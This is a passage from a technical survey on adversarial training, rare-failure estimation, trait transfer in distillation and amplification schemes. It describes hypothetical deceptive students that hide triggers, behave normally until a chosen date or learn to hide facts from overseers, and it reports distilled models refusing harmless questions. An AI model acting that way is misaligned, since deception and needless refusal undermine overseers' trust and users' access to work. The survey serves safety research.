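A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compared diverse teachers and found that even the most robust ones could give poor results. The difference in size between teacher and student did not explain this. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites evidence for another cause: when too few of the attacks on the student also work on the teacher, the student overfits to the attacks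 it saw in training.

### Christiano's three routes

In 2018 Paul Christiano discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to improve a system's worst-case behaviour. He wanted to rule out "malign" failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, but was willing to accept "benign" ones, in which it meets something unfamiliar and performs badly. This standard is too lenient for many of the guarantees in this field, since a benign failure can crash an aircraft.

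His main objection to adversarial training is that the world will always test a system more thoroughly than its designers can. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds of searching, a year of searching finds 24 failures. A million copies running for a year after deployment could then encounter about 20 more.

Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and verification also requires someone to specify what to prove. Distillation helps with the specification because engineers can use the teacher as the specification. Christiano suggested that verification could then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. A commenter objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, and that a worst-case proof would need far more answers from the teacher than training does. Christiano replied that the increase might be modest if the property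 is easy to satisfy compared with the task itself.

Transparency means looking inside the network to see what it is computing. Christiano argues that training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something useful in training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so on this argument it should reuse parts that are already active, and visible, on ordinary training data. But nobody can guarantee that transparency tools reveal every way of failing. Christiano also warned against training a model to look good when inspected with them, because this may remove only the failures that people can understand.

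### How much harder failures became to find

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that measured what adversarial training can achieve with human adversaries. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise when a new sentence in a story describes an injury to a character. Human labellers acted as the teacher. They could check tens of thousands of examples during training, but having them check every output in use would be too expensive.

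Contractors then wrote examples of injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. For some of these examples, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random examples would cost about $10,000. A contractor searching with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

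The improvement in the classifier was smaller. After three rounds of adversarial training, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were less blatant, and the classifier did as well as before on ordinary stories. But in Christiano's illustration, fixing a single failure is enough to double the time it takes to find the next one. An attacker with an hour would often still succeed, and Redwood later described its results as somewhat weak.

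### Describing an input instead of producing it

Adversarial training can't help if nobody can produce the input that causes the failure. In one of Christiano's examples, a student behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The student can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce them. Some hidden behaviours are provably infeasible to find by testing, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

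Christiano therefore proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a set of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls the description a pseudo-input. Training then penalises the student for how it would probably behave on inputs that fit the description.

In a good scheme, a safe student can pass on every allowed description, and an adversary can easily find a failing description if one exists. Christiano would not allow a description like "inputs that would make this agent want to kill everyone", because no student could pass on it.

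Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). His penalty for a student M and a description α is

P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α),

where x is an input from deployment. If there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in M's input, and M fails 90% of the time when they do, the penalty is 0.009. Far-fetched descriptions carry little weight because they have a low probability of applying, so there is less need to forbid them in advance.

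The penalty is at most M's total probability of failure, and equals it if the description covers every failure. The description "any input" would therefore always give the right total, but the overseer, who has to estimate these probabilities, wouldn't know which inputs to examine. A narrower description makes the estimate easier.

Hubinger's overseer is a person who can use M for help, so an untrustworthy M could corrupt its own evaluation. He suggests using an earlier version of M that people already trust. In distillation, a safe teacher could help the overseer instead if it can reason about hypothetical situations, which rules out the reactor planner.

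The scheme works only if the overseer's low estimates are correct and every dangerous student has a description that reveals the danger and that the adversary can find. There must also be a safe student that can convince the overseer that it is safe. Hubinger considers this last requirement the most critical.

Meeting it depends on transparency, because nobody can run M on an input they can't produce. The overseer would have to find the part of M that checks for the factors and work out what M does next. Designers could inspect the trained network, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose a more readable architecture. Hubinger thinks the scheme is unlikely to work without some such method.

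One commenter objected that the adversary's job may be as hard as before, because it has to come up with the trigger in advance, while the student only has to recognise it. If the student is already set to respond to a trigger, it must represent that trigger somewhere, and good enough transparency tools could help the adversary find it. But a student might become dangerous only after it learns something new or has more time to think, in which case there would be no stored trigger to find.

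Another commenter worried that training on the penalty would produce students that merely look acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns. He hoped it would be an ordinary overfitting problem, because the penalty has to work only until a student becomes deceptive.

### Perturbing the student's activations

Latent adversarial training is a practical relative of this idea. Instead of changing the prompt, the adversary changes the numbers that the network passes from one layer to the next. If f is the part of the network before the change and g is the part after it, the output becomes

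g(f(x) + δ), with the size of δ below a fixed limit.

The adversary chooses a change δ to the network's activations that makes a harmful answer more likely, and training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the harmless answer anyway. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also train on ordinary requests with the activations unchanged, to keep the model useful. For more capable models, a KL-divergence version of this second loss term preserved abilities better.

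A single δ can represent many prompts with the same effect on the network, and the adversary doesn't have to find any of them. A δ can also represent a state that no prompt would produce, just as the ranges in the earlier two-unit network allowed values that no single input gives. Christiano had warned that an adversary with too much control over a model's internal computation could always make the model fail.

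The limit on δ is meant to prevent this, but no theory connects it to the effects of real triggers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, sets the limit at 6.0 and searches for each δ with 16 steps of gradient descent. A trigger that moves the activations by 7 would be outside the range covered in training, and 16 steps may also miss the worst change within that range.

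Recent work has tried to reduce the resources that adversarial training needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful. Its method trains on abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviours, and it reports similar robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a less resource-intensive alternative to updating all of a model's parameters during adversarial training.

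### Estimating failures too rare to find

Testers can also try to estimate how often a student fails when the failures are too rare to turn up in random tests. Hubinger gives a formula for the risk that remains after a student passes random tests. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, a student that has passed n independent tests will fail at least once in its next m decisions with probability m/(m + n + 1). After a million passed tests, this probability is about 1% for the next 10,000 decisions and 50% for the next million.

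A rare failure can also become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic action from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and a separate internal feature controls each direction. If each feature is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. Training could reduce this estimate directly, as a form of relaxed adversarial training. But if the features are not independent, the true probability could be vastly higher.

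Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two approaches to estimating how often random input would make a model choose a particular next token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these with 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

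- **Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the difference. If that distribution makes a failing input 500,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/500,000 of a failure.
- **Activation extrapolation** estimates the probability from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs. The best version splits each set of values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

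Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling has to find failing inputs, so training a model to lower the estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. It also fails when finding those inputs is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

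Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Their method works on the network's activations and approaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages has a 10% chance of following from the one before, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but each stage is easy to observe.

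When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, the staged method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is usually the safer mistake for a catastrophic failure.

Other work fixes the prompt and estimates the risk from the model's random choices. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer the model's activations towards harmful outputs and then correct for the steering. According to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, this makes sampling 10 to 20 times as efficient for harmful outputs with a probability of around one in 10,000.

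Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights to make a chosen event more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In the tests that were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, counting the computation used to alter the model.

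The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. The altered model can also concentrate on the easiest ways to fail. If a failure can happen in two equally likely ways and the altered model almost never produces one of them, the estimate will usually be about half the true probability, and nothing in the samples will show the error.

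In the longer term, the Alignment Research Center aims to avoid this search. Its *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that would use an explanation of a network's structure to estimate the network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does. The explanation could be as large as the network and unreadable to people.

These experiments estimate the probability of particular outputs, but Yang and colleagues' method could also estimate the probability that a student disagrees with its teacher, because it works with any yes-or-no test of the output. The method uses a separate signal to guide the changes to the model, so a slow teacher would have to judge only the final samples. At the reactor planner's speed, 128 judgements would take about a minute and a half. Designers would still need a faster signal to guide the changes towards disagreements.

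## Which traits language models inherit from their teachers

Testers can find a student's failures faster if they know what it is likely to have lost, and experiments that train one language model on another give some idea of this. These experiments can show that a training method loses a certain kind of behaviour, but not that a student inherits a guarantee, because the teachers' behaviour comes from training and has not been proven. If a method loses a kind of behaviour, any safety argument that relies on it is in doubt for the student, even if the argument is proven for the teacher.

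### Safety that survives further training

Most language models learn to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, and later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of this training. SafeLM-1.7B resists such damage better because its developers rewrote unsafe text in its pretraining data as safe explanations or refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can inherit this resistance. Their main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining.

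Shang and colleagues trained one version on-policy and another off-policy, on text the teacher generated. They then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four test sets.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher (SafeLM-1.7B with ordinary safety training) | 0.16 | 0.80 |
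| Student, on-policy | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| Student, off-policy | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |

Before the extra fine-tuning, both distilled students looked as safe as the teacher. Afterwards, the on-policy student failed six times as often as the teacher, and the off-policy student failed three times as often as the on-policy one. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference between the students to training on the student's own text. However, the off-policy version also used forward KL and the on-policy version reverse KL, so the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

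The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. After training on mathematics, distilled Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters failed 11.6% and 11.9% of the time, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% for those given ordinary safety training. When harmful examples made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, the distilled SmolLM2 student did no better than one with ordinary safety training, while the teacher remained much safer. All these results come from a single teacher.

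A planner's proof does not cover this danger because a planner has no weights to fine-tune. But if a network is trained to imitate the planner, someone may later fine-tune that network for a new task.

### Distilling a model after unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing some knowledge, but the knowledge often stays in the weights and returns after a little retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested a remedy on small models trained on English and either Korean or arithmetic. It suppressed part of what a teacher knew, trained a randomly initialized student on the teacher's outputs, and then tried to reteach the suppressed knowledge. For comparison, it used models pretrained on data that never contained that knowledge. The distilled students resisted relearning better than the suppressed teachers.

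A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. This is useful when the teacher has dangerous knowledge that doesn't appear in those outputs. But if the teacher has a safeguard that never appears in the training outputs, the student won't learn that either.

Shang and colleagues tried something similar with a teacher pretrained without hazardous biology and a student, Zephyr-7B, that had already learned it in pretraining. After distillation, fine-tuning the student on mathematics raised its score on a hazardous-biology test only from 31.3% to 32.0%. When a standard unlearning method was used instead of distillation, the score rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. Fine-tuning on biology would have been a harder test.

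### Broad knowledge and rare triggers

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two traits. They trained some teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students then learned from 3,000 examples unrelated to either trait, which were number sequences or answers to general questions. The students trained on either sampled text or the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens.

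The table shows results for students the same size as their teachers. The trigger here consists of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". All figures are percentages.

| Training | GPQA score, Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA score, Gemma-4B | Triggered refusals, Qwen3-1.7B | Triggered refusals, Gemma-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 56.6 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Student before distillation | 24.2 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
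| Numbers, sampled text | 27.3 | 31.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Numbers, probabilities | 26.3 | 28.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| General questions, sampled text | 27.3 | 35.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| General questions, probabilities | 29.8 | 35.9 | 69.0 | 85.5 |

Training on the teacher's sampled text transferred almost none of the triggered refusal to the student, but training on the teacher's probabilities for general questions transferred most of it. A sampled answer shows only one token at each position, while the probabilities also show how close the teacher came to starting a refusal.

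Mansurov and colleagues conclude that broad traits pass to students more easily than rare ones, which holds when students train on text sampled from their teachers but not when they train on the teachers' probabilities on general questions. In the second case, the students gained less than a fifth of the teachers' improvement on GPQA but at least two-thirds of their triggered refusals.

The evidence that knowledge passes through number sequences is also uneven. In a control experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter student improved by 2.0 points on GPQA after training on numbers from a teacher that had never trained on the questions, and by 3.5 points when the teacher had. The difference is three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, the difference was 8.9 points, but Gemma students hardly improved on that test. Most settings had only one training run.

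A triggered refusal resembles many of a safe teacher's protective actions, such as stopping when the road is blocked. When the teacher is a language model, training the student on the teacher's full output probabilities may help it learn such actions. A planner that always outputs a single action provides no probabilities for the alternatives, so the designer has to include the rare situations that call for protective actions in the training data.

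### Teachers' mistakes and other side effects

Students may copy a teacher's errors more readily than its correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) compared distilled students with similar networks trained without the teacher's outputs. Most were image and audio models. The language models were tiny networks that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and the students among them learned from both the teacher's probabilities and the true text. Distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right.

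Part of this asymmetry may come from the measure, because two networks trained on the same text already agree on many correct answers, which leaves less room to increase agreement there. But making the student larger didn't remove the asymmetry. As Mason-Williams and colleagues widened the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to its full width, the added agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4 times and the added agreement on errors grew more than five times.

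Safety proofs cover only particular properties, so the teacher may still make mistakes they don't rule out. These results suggest that a good student will copy those mistakes too.

Reasoning models show that several habits can change at once, in different directions. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, including students of DeepSeek-R1. They compared these with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same kind:

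| Test | Instruction-tuned, % | Distilled, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Private details leaked, after examples that encourage leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |

The students may have inherited the stereotypes from their teachers, or learning to reason at length may have weakened the effects of their earlier training. Kini and colleagues did not test the teachers, and only that comparison could distinguish these explanations.

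### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-workers discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they prompt the teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The same method can pass on misaligned behaviour.

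Cloud and co-workers also proved a theorem for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. Suppose a small change Δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the network's outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. In the simplest case, where the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first training step is

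step = η JᵀJΔ, so that step · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0,

where η is the learning rate. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The theorem doesn't say that it moves far enough to show the trait. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because the prompt changes no weights.

Follow-up studies disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on 10,000 number sequences written by a teacher with a preference for wolves. With a medium-sized addition, the student's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt used in training. The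 effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only under this kind of low-rank training.

The requirement that teacher and student share starting weights has less support. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the original finding that subliminal learning disappears between different base models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, pretraining data, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism, Stalin and New York City between model families.

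Ordinary text may carry faint traces of its subject even after filtering, which would help explain transfer between model families. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, could often identify the hidden topic by comparing the meaning of filtered text with that of clean text. Their method reached a correlation of 0.83 with the true topics when they knew which teacher had written the text and 0.46 when they didn't. But meaning can't be the whole explanation. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

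A planner or lookup table shares no weights with its student, so it can't pass on traits in the way the theorem describes. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student, so unwanted traits are more likely to transfer, and filtering the training text is not enough to keep them out. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty suppresses such traits better early in training than late, but that a stronger penalty also interferes with learning the intended task.

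### Exposure, signal and similarity

Whether a student inherits a trait seems to depend most on how much of the trait the training signal reveals. In Gemma-4B, training on probabilities for general questions produced 85.5% refusals with the trigger made of common words and 42–46% with the other three triggers. Training on probabilities for number sequences produced only 2% with the common words, but 16% and 35% with two triggers made of numbers. Each kind of data worked best for triggers built from similar material, though the pattern was weaker in Qwen. On-policy training also reveals more of the trait, because the teacher can correct unsafe text that it would never write itself.

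Breadth may matter mainly because a broad trait affects more of the outputs. None of these experiments varied breadth while keeping exposure the same.

A student that is more similar to its teacher more readily inherits hidden preferences and resistance to fine-tuning, but it can also keep knowledge that the teacher has lost. This may explain why training on a fixed dataset made unlearning more robust in students with random weights, while off-policy distillation from SafeLM gave no lasting protection. The SafeLM student had already learned from ordinary web text, and its unsafe behavior could return.

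### An audit of student against teacher

A student can have a higher average score than its teacher and still lose the behaviour that matters. Suppose 1% of test prompts contain a trigger. The teacher handles all of these correctly and 95% of the others, for an average of 95.05%. A student that fails on every trigger but handles 97% of the others correctly averages 96.03%.

A high safety score can also come from refusing more of everything. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, propose a theoretical measure of how well a model tells hazardous requests from ordinary ones:

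K = log[R/(1−R)] + log[S/(1−S)],

where R is the share of ordinary requests it answers and S the share of hazardous ones it refuses. In one published experiment, K stayed near 3.47 as the refusal threshold changed. At that value, a model could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones. It could raise its refusals to 95% without any better judgement, but it would then answer only 63% of ordinary requests.

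Wang recommends choosing the capabilities that matter for the intended use, testing each under conditions that strain it, and stating which losses are acceptable. Experimenters should list these capabilities before they see the results. The forum post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that they may otherwise concentrate on the traits that happened to transfer.

The audit needs the teacher, the student before distillation and, where possible, a control student whose teacher lacks the trait. It also needs several distilled students. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that training on one sampled answer per question makes each student's own answers less varied but still leaves separately trained students different from one another. Nief and colleagues saw more variation from resampling the teacher's data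 than from repeating the training, so each student should have a fresh sample. Testers can then compare the models under four conditions:

1. **Ordinary inputs.** Use requests like those expected in deployment, and report harmful compliance and needless refusals separately.
2. **Rare triggers.** Test each known hazard by itself, with and without the system prompt used in training. If a student passes 299 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate on that hazard is below 1% with 95% confidence. Score the meaning of each answer: when Mansurov and colleagues looked for the teacher's exact refusal sentence, they found it in 0% of the students' answers, even where a judge model counted 85.5% as refusals.
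3. **Long conversations.** Let the student hold whole conversations, and at several points ask the teacher how it would reply to the same history. Run the teacher from the start as well, since the student's earlier text can mislead it. None of the experiments above tested this, although a student that errs independently on one turn in a thousand will err in about 5% of 50-turn conversations.
4. **Further fine-tuning.** Fine-tune copies of the models on harmless data, then on data with a small share of harmful examples, and repeat the first three tests. If the teacher can't be fine-tuned, compare the students with a fixed limit on failures.

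If the teacher has a proven guarantee, testers should also check whether the student satisfies it. A single violation in a situation the proof covers shows that the student did not inherit the guarantee, however closely the two models' scores agree.

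## Distillation repeated in amplification schemes

In iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training very capable AI systems, each student becomes part of the next teacher. A loss of safety that looks tolerable in one student can therefore grow over later rounds.

### The cycle and the induction behind it

The scheme needs a person, H, and a model, X, which may know nothing at first. It repeats these steps:

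1. **Amplify.** H receives a question, puts subquestions to several copies of X, and uses their replies to answer it.
2. **Distil.** X trains to give the group's answer directly.
3. **Repeat.** H works with copies of the improved X on harder questions.

In the first round X's replies are useless, so X learns to answer only what H can answer alone. If every question splits into ten subquestions, X learns to imitate a group of 11 people in the second round, 111 in the third and 1,111 in the fourth. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that perfect imitation with unlimited training would lead to "HCH", an enormous tree of people who consult one another.

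The safety argument is an induction. H is aligned to begin with. If X is aligned, so is H working with copies of X, and if that group is aligned, so is the student trained on its answers. Every student in the sequence is then aligned, however capable it becomes. Alignment here concerns motives. In comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano says the scheme aims to prevent intentional catastrophes, not catastrophic mistakes.

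The induction requires more of distillation than a single use does. Each student has to be as safe as its teacher, because the next round starts from that student. If the guarantee weakens a little at each step, it holds for only a limited number of rounds. The student must also be safe on the next round's subquestions, which may differ from the questions it trained on. And amplification has to add more ability than distillation loses, or the cycle makes no progress.

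Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how quickly alignment degrades when the imitation is inexact. He thought a student exactly like its teacher but slightly less clever would probably be fine, but one that merely looks the same to a human judge could have any flaw the judge can't see. For example, it might write a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also secretly sends radio signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is unrealistic. He relies instead on a more capable overseer and on training for worst-case behaviour, and in 2017 he called the robustness of that training the largest technical uncertainty in his approach.

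### Experiments on algorithmic tasks

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five computing problems, using a short program in place of the person to split each question and combine the replies. In one task, the model is given a shuffle of 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after the shuffle is repeated many times. To find the position after 20 repeats, the program queries X for the position after 10, then queries it again for where an item in that position would be after 10 more.

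| Task | What the model has to find | Calls to the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | An item's position after up to 63 repeats of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
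| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The cycle needed only thousands of calls to the program, compared with the tens of millions of correct answers needed for ordinary training, because a second network soon learned to imitate the program.

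OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its "very early stages". The experiments measured correctness, not safety. Conditions were favourable because the simplest questions always received correct answers and the program could catch some errors. In the shortest-path task, for instance, it checked that the first step X proposed was a real link and reported an inconclusive result if it wasn't.

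The results show how errors pass between levels. The trained model X was always somewhat less accurate than the group it imitated. The group was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level simpler, because it needed several correct replies at once. AlphaZero's training follows a similar cycle, but the outcome of each game provides an outside check. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks with no such check, where the goal is defined only by how the expert H splits questions and combines answers.

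### How errors grow over rounds

Suppose that each question splits into ten subquestions, three levels deep. Answering one question takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls. If each call independently gives a bad answer with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − 0.999^1,111 ≈ 67%.

A distilled student answers in a single call, but it does not escape this arithmetic. Let ε be the probability that a student departs badly from its teacher on a question, and e the probability that its answer is bad by H's own standards. If one bad reply is enough to spoil the group's answer, then

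e(next student) ≤ 10 × e(this student) + ε.

The first student imitates H alone, so its e is ε. The next three have upper bounds on e of 11ε, 111ε and 1,111ε. If ε is 0.001 and errors are independent, the fourth student gives a bad answer 67% of the time. Yet an audit that compared each student only with its immediate teacher would find 99.9% agreement in every round. The audit has to judge each student by H's standards, which becomes difficult once the questions are too hard for H.

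This is a worst case, because H may notice a bad reply. If H lets through a fraction c of the bad replies, the factor of 10 becomes 10c. At c = 5% the factor is 0.5 and e never rises above 2ε, while at c = 20% the factor is 2 and e roughly doubles each round. With ten subquestions per question, H therefore has to catch more than 90% of bad replies to keep the errors bounded.

Christiano's other remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several fairly reliable copies into a more reliable group. In the simplest version, three copies answer each question and the majority wins. The group gives a bad answer only if at least two copies do, which has a probability of about 3ε², or three in a million. Over 1,111 questions, this lowers the chance of any bad answer from 67% to about 0.3%, but takes three times as many calls.

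Because open-ended questions have no single correct answer to vote for, Christiano suggested that the three copies discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This helps only if good copies can recognise good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, and the copies can't tell them apart, the failure rate stays at 1%.

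Long tasks are harder still because three good copies may have three different plans, and once the group takes the first step of one, the other two copies may not know how to continue. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also win the discussion.

### Errors that the copies share

The 0.3% figure is correct only if the three copies fail independently, but copies of one network share the same weights and training data. Suppose a tenth of the bad answers come from flaws common to every copy. Voting can't remove those, so each question still has a failure probability of at least 0.0001. The chance of a bad answer among 1,111 questions is then about 11%, and even a thousand voters could not bring it below 10.5%. If the copies share all their errors, voting doesn't help and the chance is 67% again.

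Errors can also cluster across questions. In the extreme case, either all 1,111 answers are good or all are bad. The chance of any bad answer is then only 0.1%, but when it happens, every reply H receives is bad. Because the replies agree with one another, H gets no warning.

Repeating the cycle can entrench a shared flaw, because the next student trains on answers that contain it, and copies of that student then vote in the next round. KataGo, for example, still misjudged rings of stones after many rounds of distilling search into its network.

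In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that voting doesn't help with errors of this kind. He distinguishes a random lapse from an "attack", an input that reliably makes an agent stop cooperating. If a clever argument persuades one copy of a person to sabotage the group, it will persuade every other copy who reads it.

His proposed remedy is security amplification, which splits a question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To measure simplicity, he imagines asking a person to pick questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

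k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Many larger questions can lead to a subquestion such as "When did this happen?", so a person is more likely to come up with it than with any one of those larger questions. Christiano calculates that, with 16 subquestions per question, each subquestion is simpler than the original question if it leaves out about 5 bits of information about the original. Repeated splitting should then reduce every question to very simple ones.

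People can partly test whether those questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, but he would not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doubts that his definition of complexity is the right one.

The splitting also makes the system less capable. Nobody in the group reads a whole French sentence, so its translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system may have no French beyond what it can look up in a dictionary. Distillation adds another weakness because the student processes each question whole. Although the student is trained on answers from a well-protected group, an input that confuses its own network can still make it fail.

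### Learning by imitation or by reward

The student can learn by imitating the group's answers, or by producing its own answers and training to maximise the group's approval. Christiano prefers training for approval, while Hubinger is more optimistic about imitation.

Imitation requires the overseer to produce good answers that the student can copy. This becomes a problem when the group grows much more capable than any network of the student's size. Christiano gives the example of a teacher that stacks blocks quickly and whose tower stays up 99% of the time. A clumsier student that copies the speed drops the tower every time. The student would do better to work slowly, but the teacher never demonstrates that. The teacher could simplify its behaviour for the student, but it would need to know the student's limits well.

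Approval only requires the overseer to judge answers, which is often easier than producing them. The student could then offer ideas that no person would have thought of. But the overseer has to know whatever the student knows about its answer. If the student draws a picture by altering an existing one, it needs to look at only that picture, while an overseer who wants to rule out copying has to consider every existing picture.

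The overseer's mistakes also affect the two methods differently. If the overseer does something terrible at random 1% of the time, a perfect imitator does too. If the overseer instead gives a random score 1% of the time, the average score of each answer changes by at most 0.01, so a student trained on approval should still avoid terrible answers.

If the mistakes are consistent, imitation has the advantage instead. Suppose one rare kind of persuasive but harmful answer always wins approval. An imitator produces it only as often as the group does, while a student that maximises approval has a reason to produce it whenever it can. Hubinger warns that such a student may also learn to hide facts from the overseer or make its workings harder to read. If it takes years to discover that an idea is bad, approval may look like the better method in the meantime.

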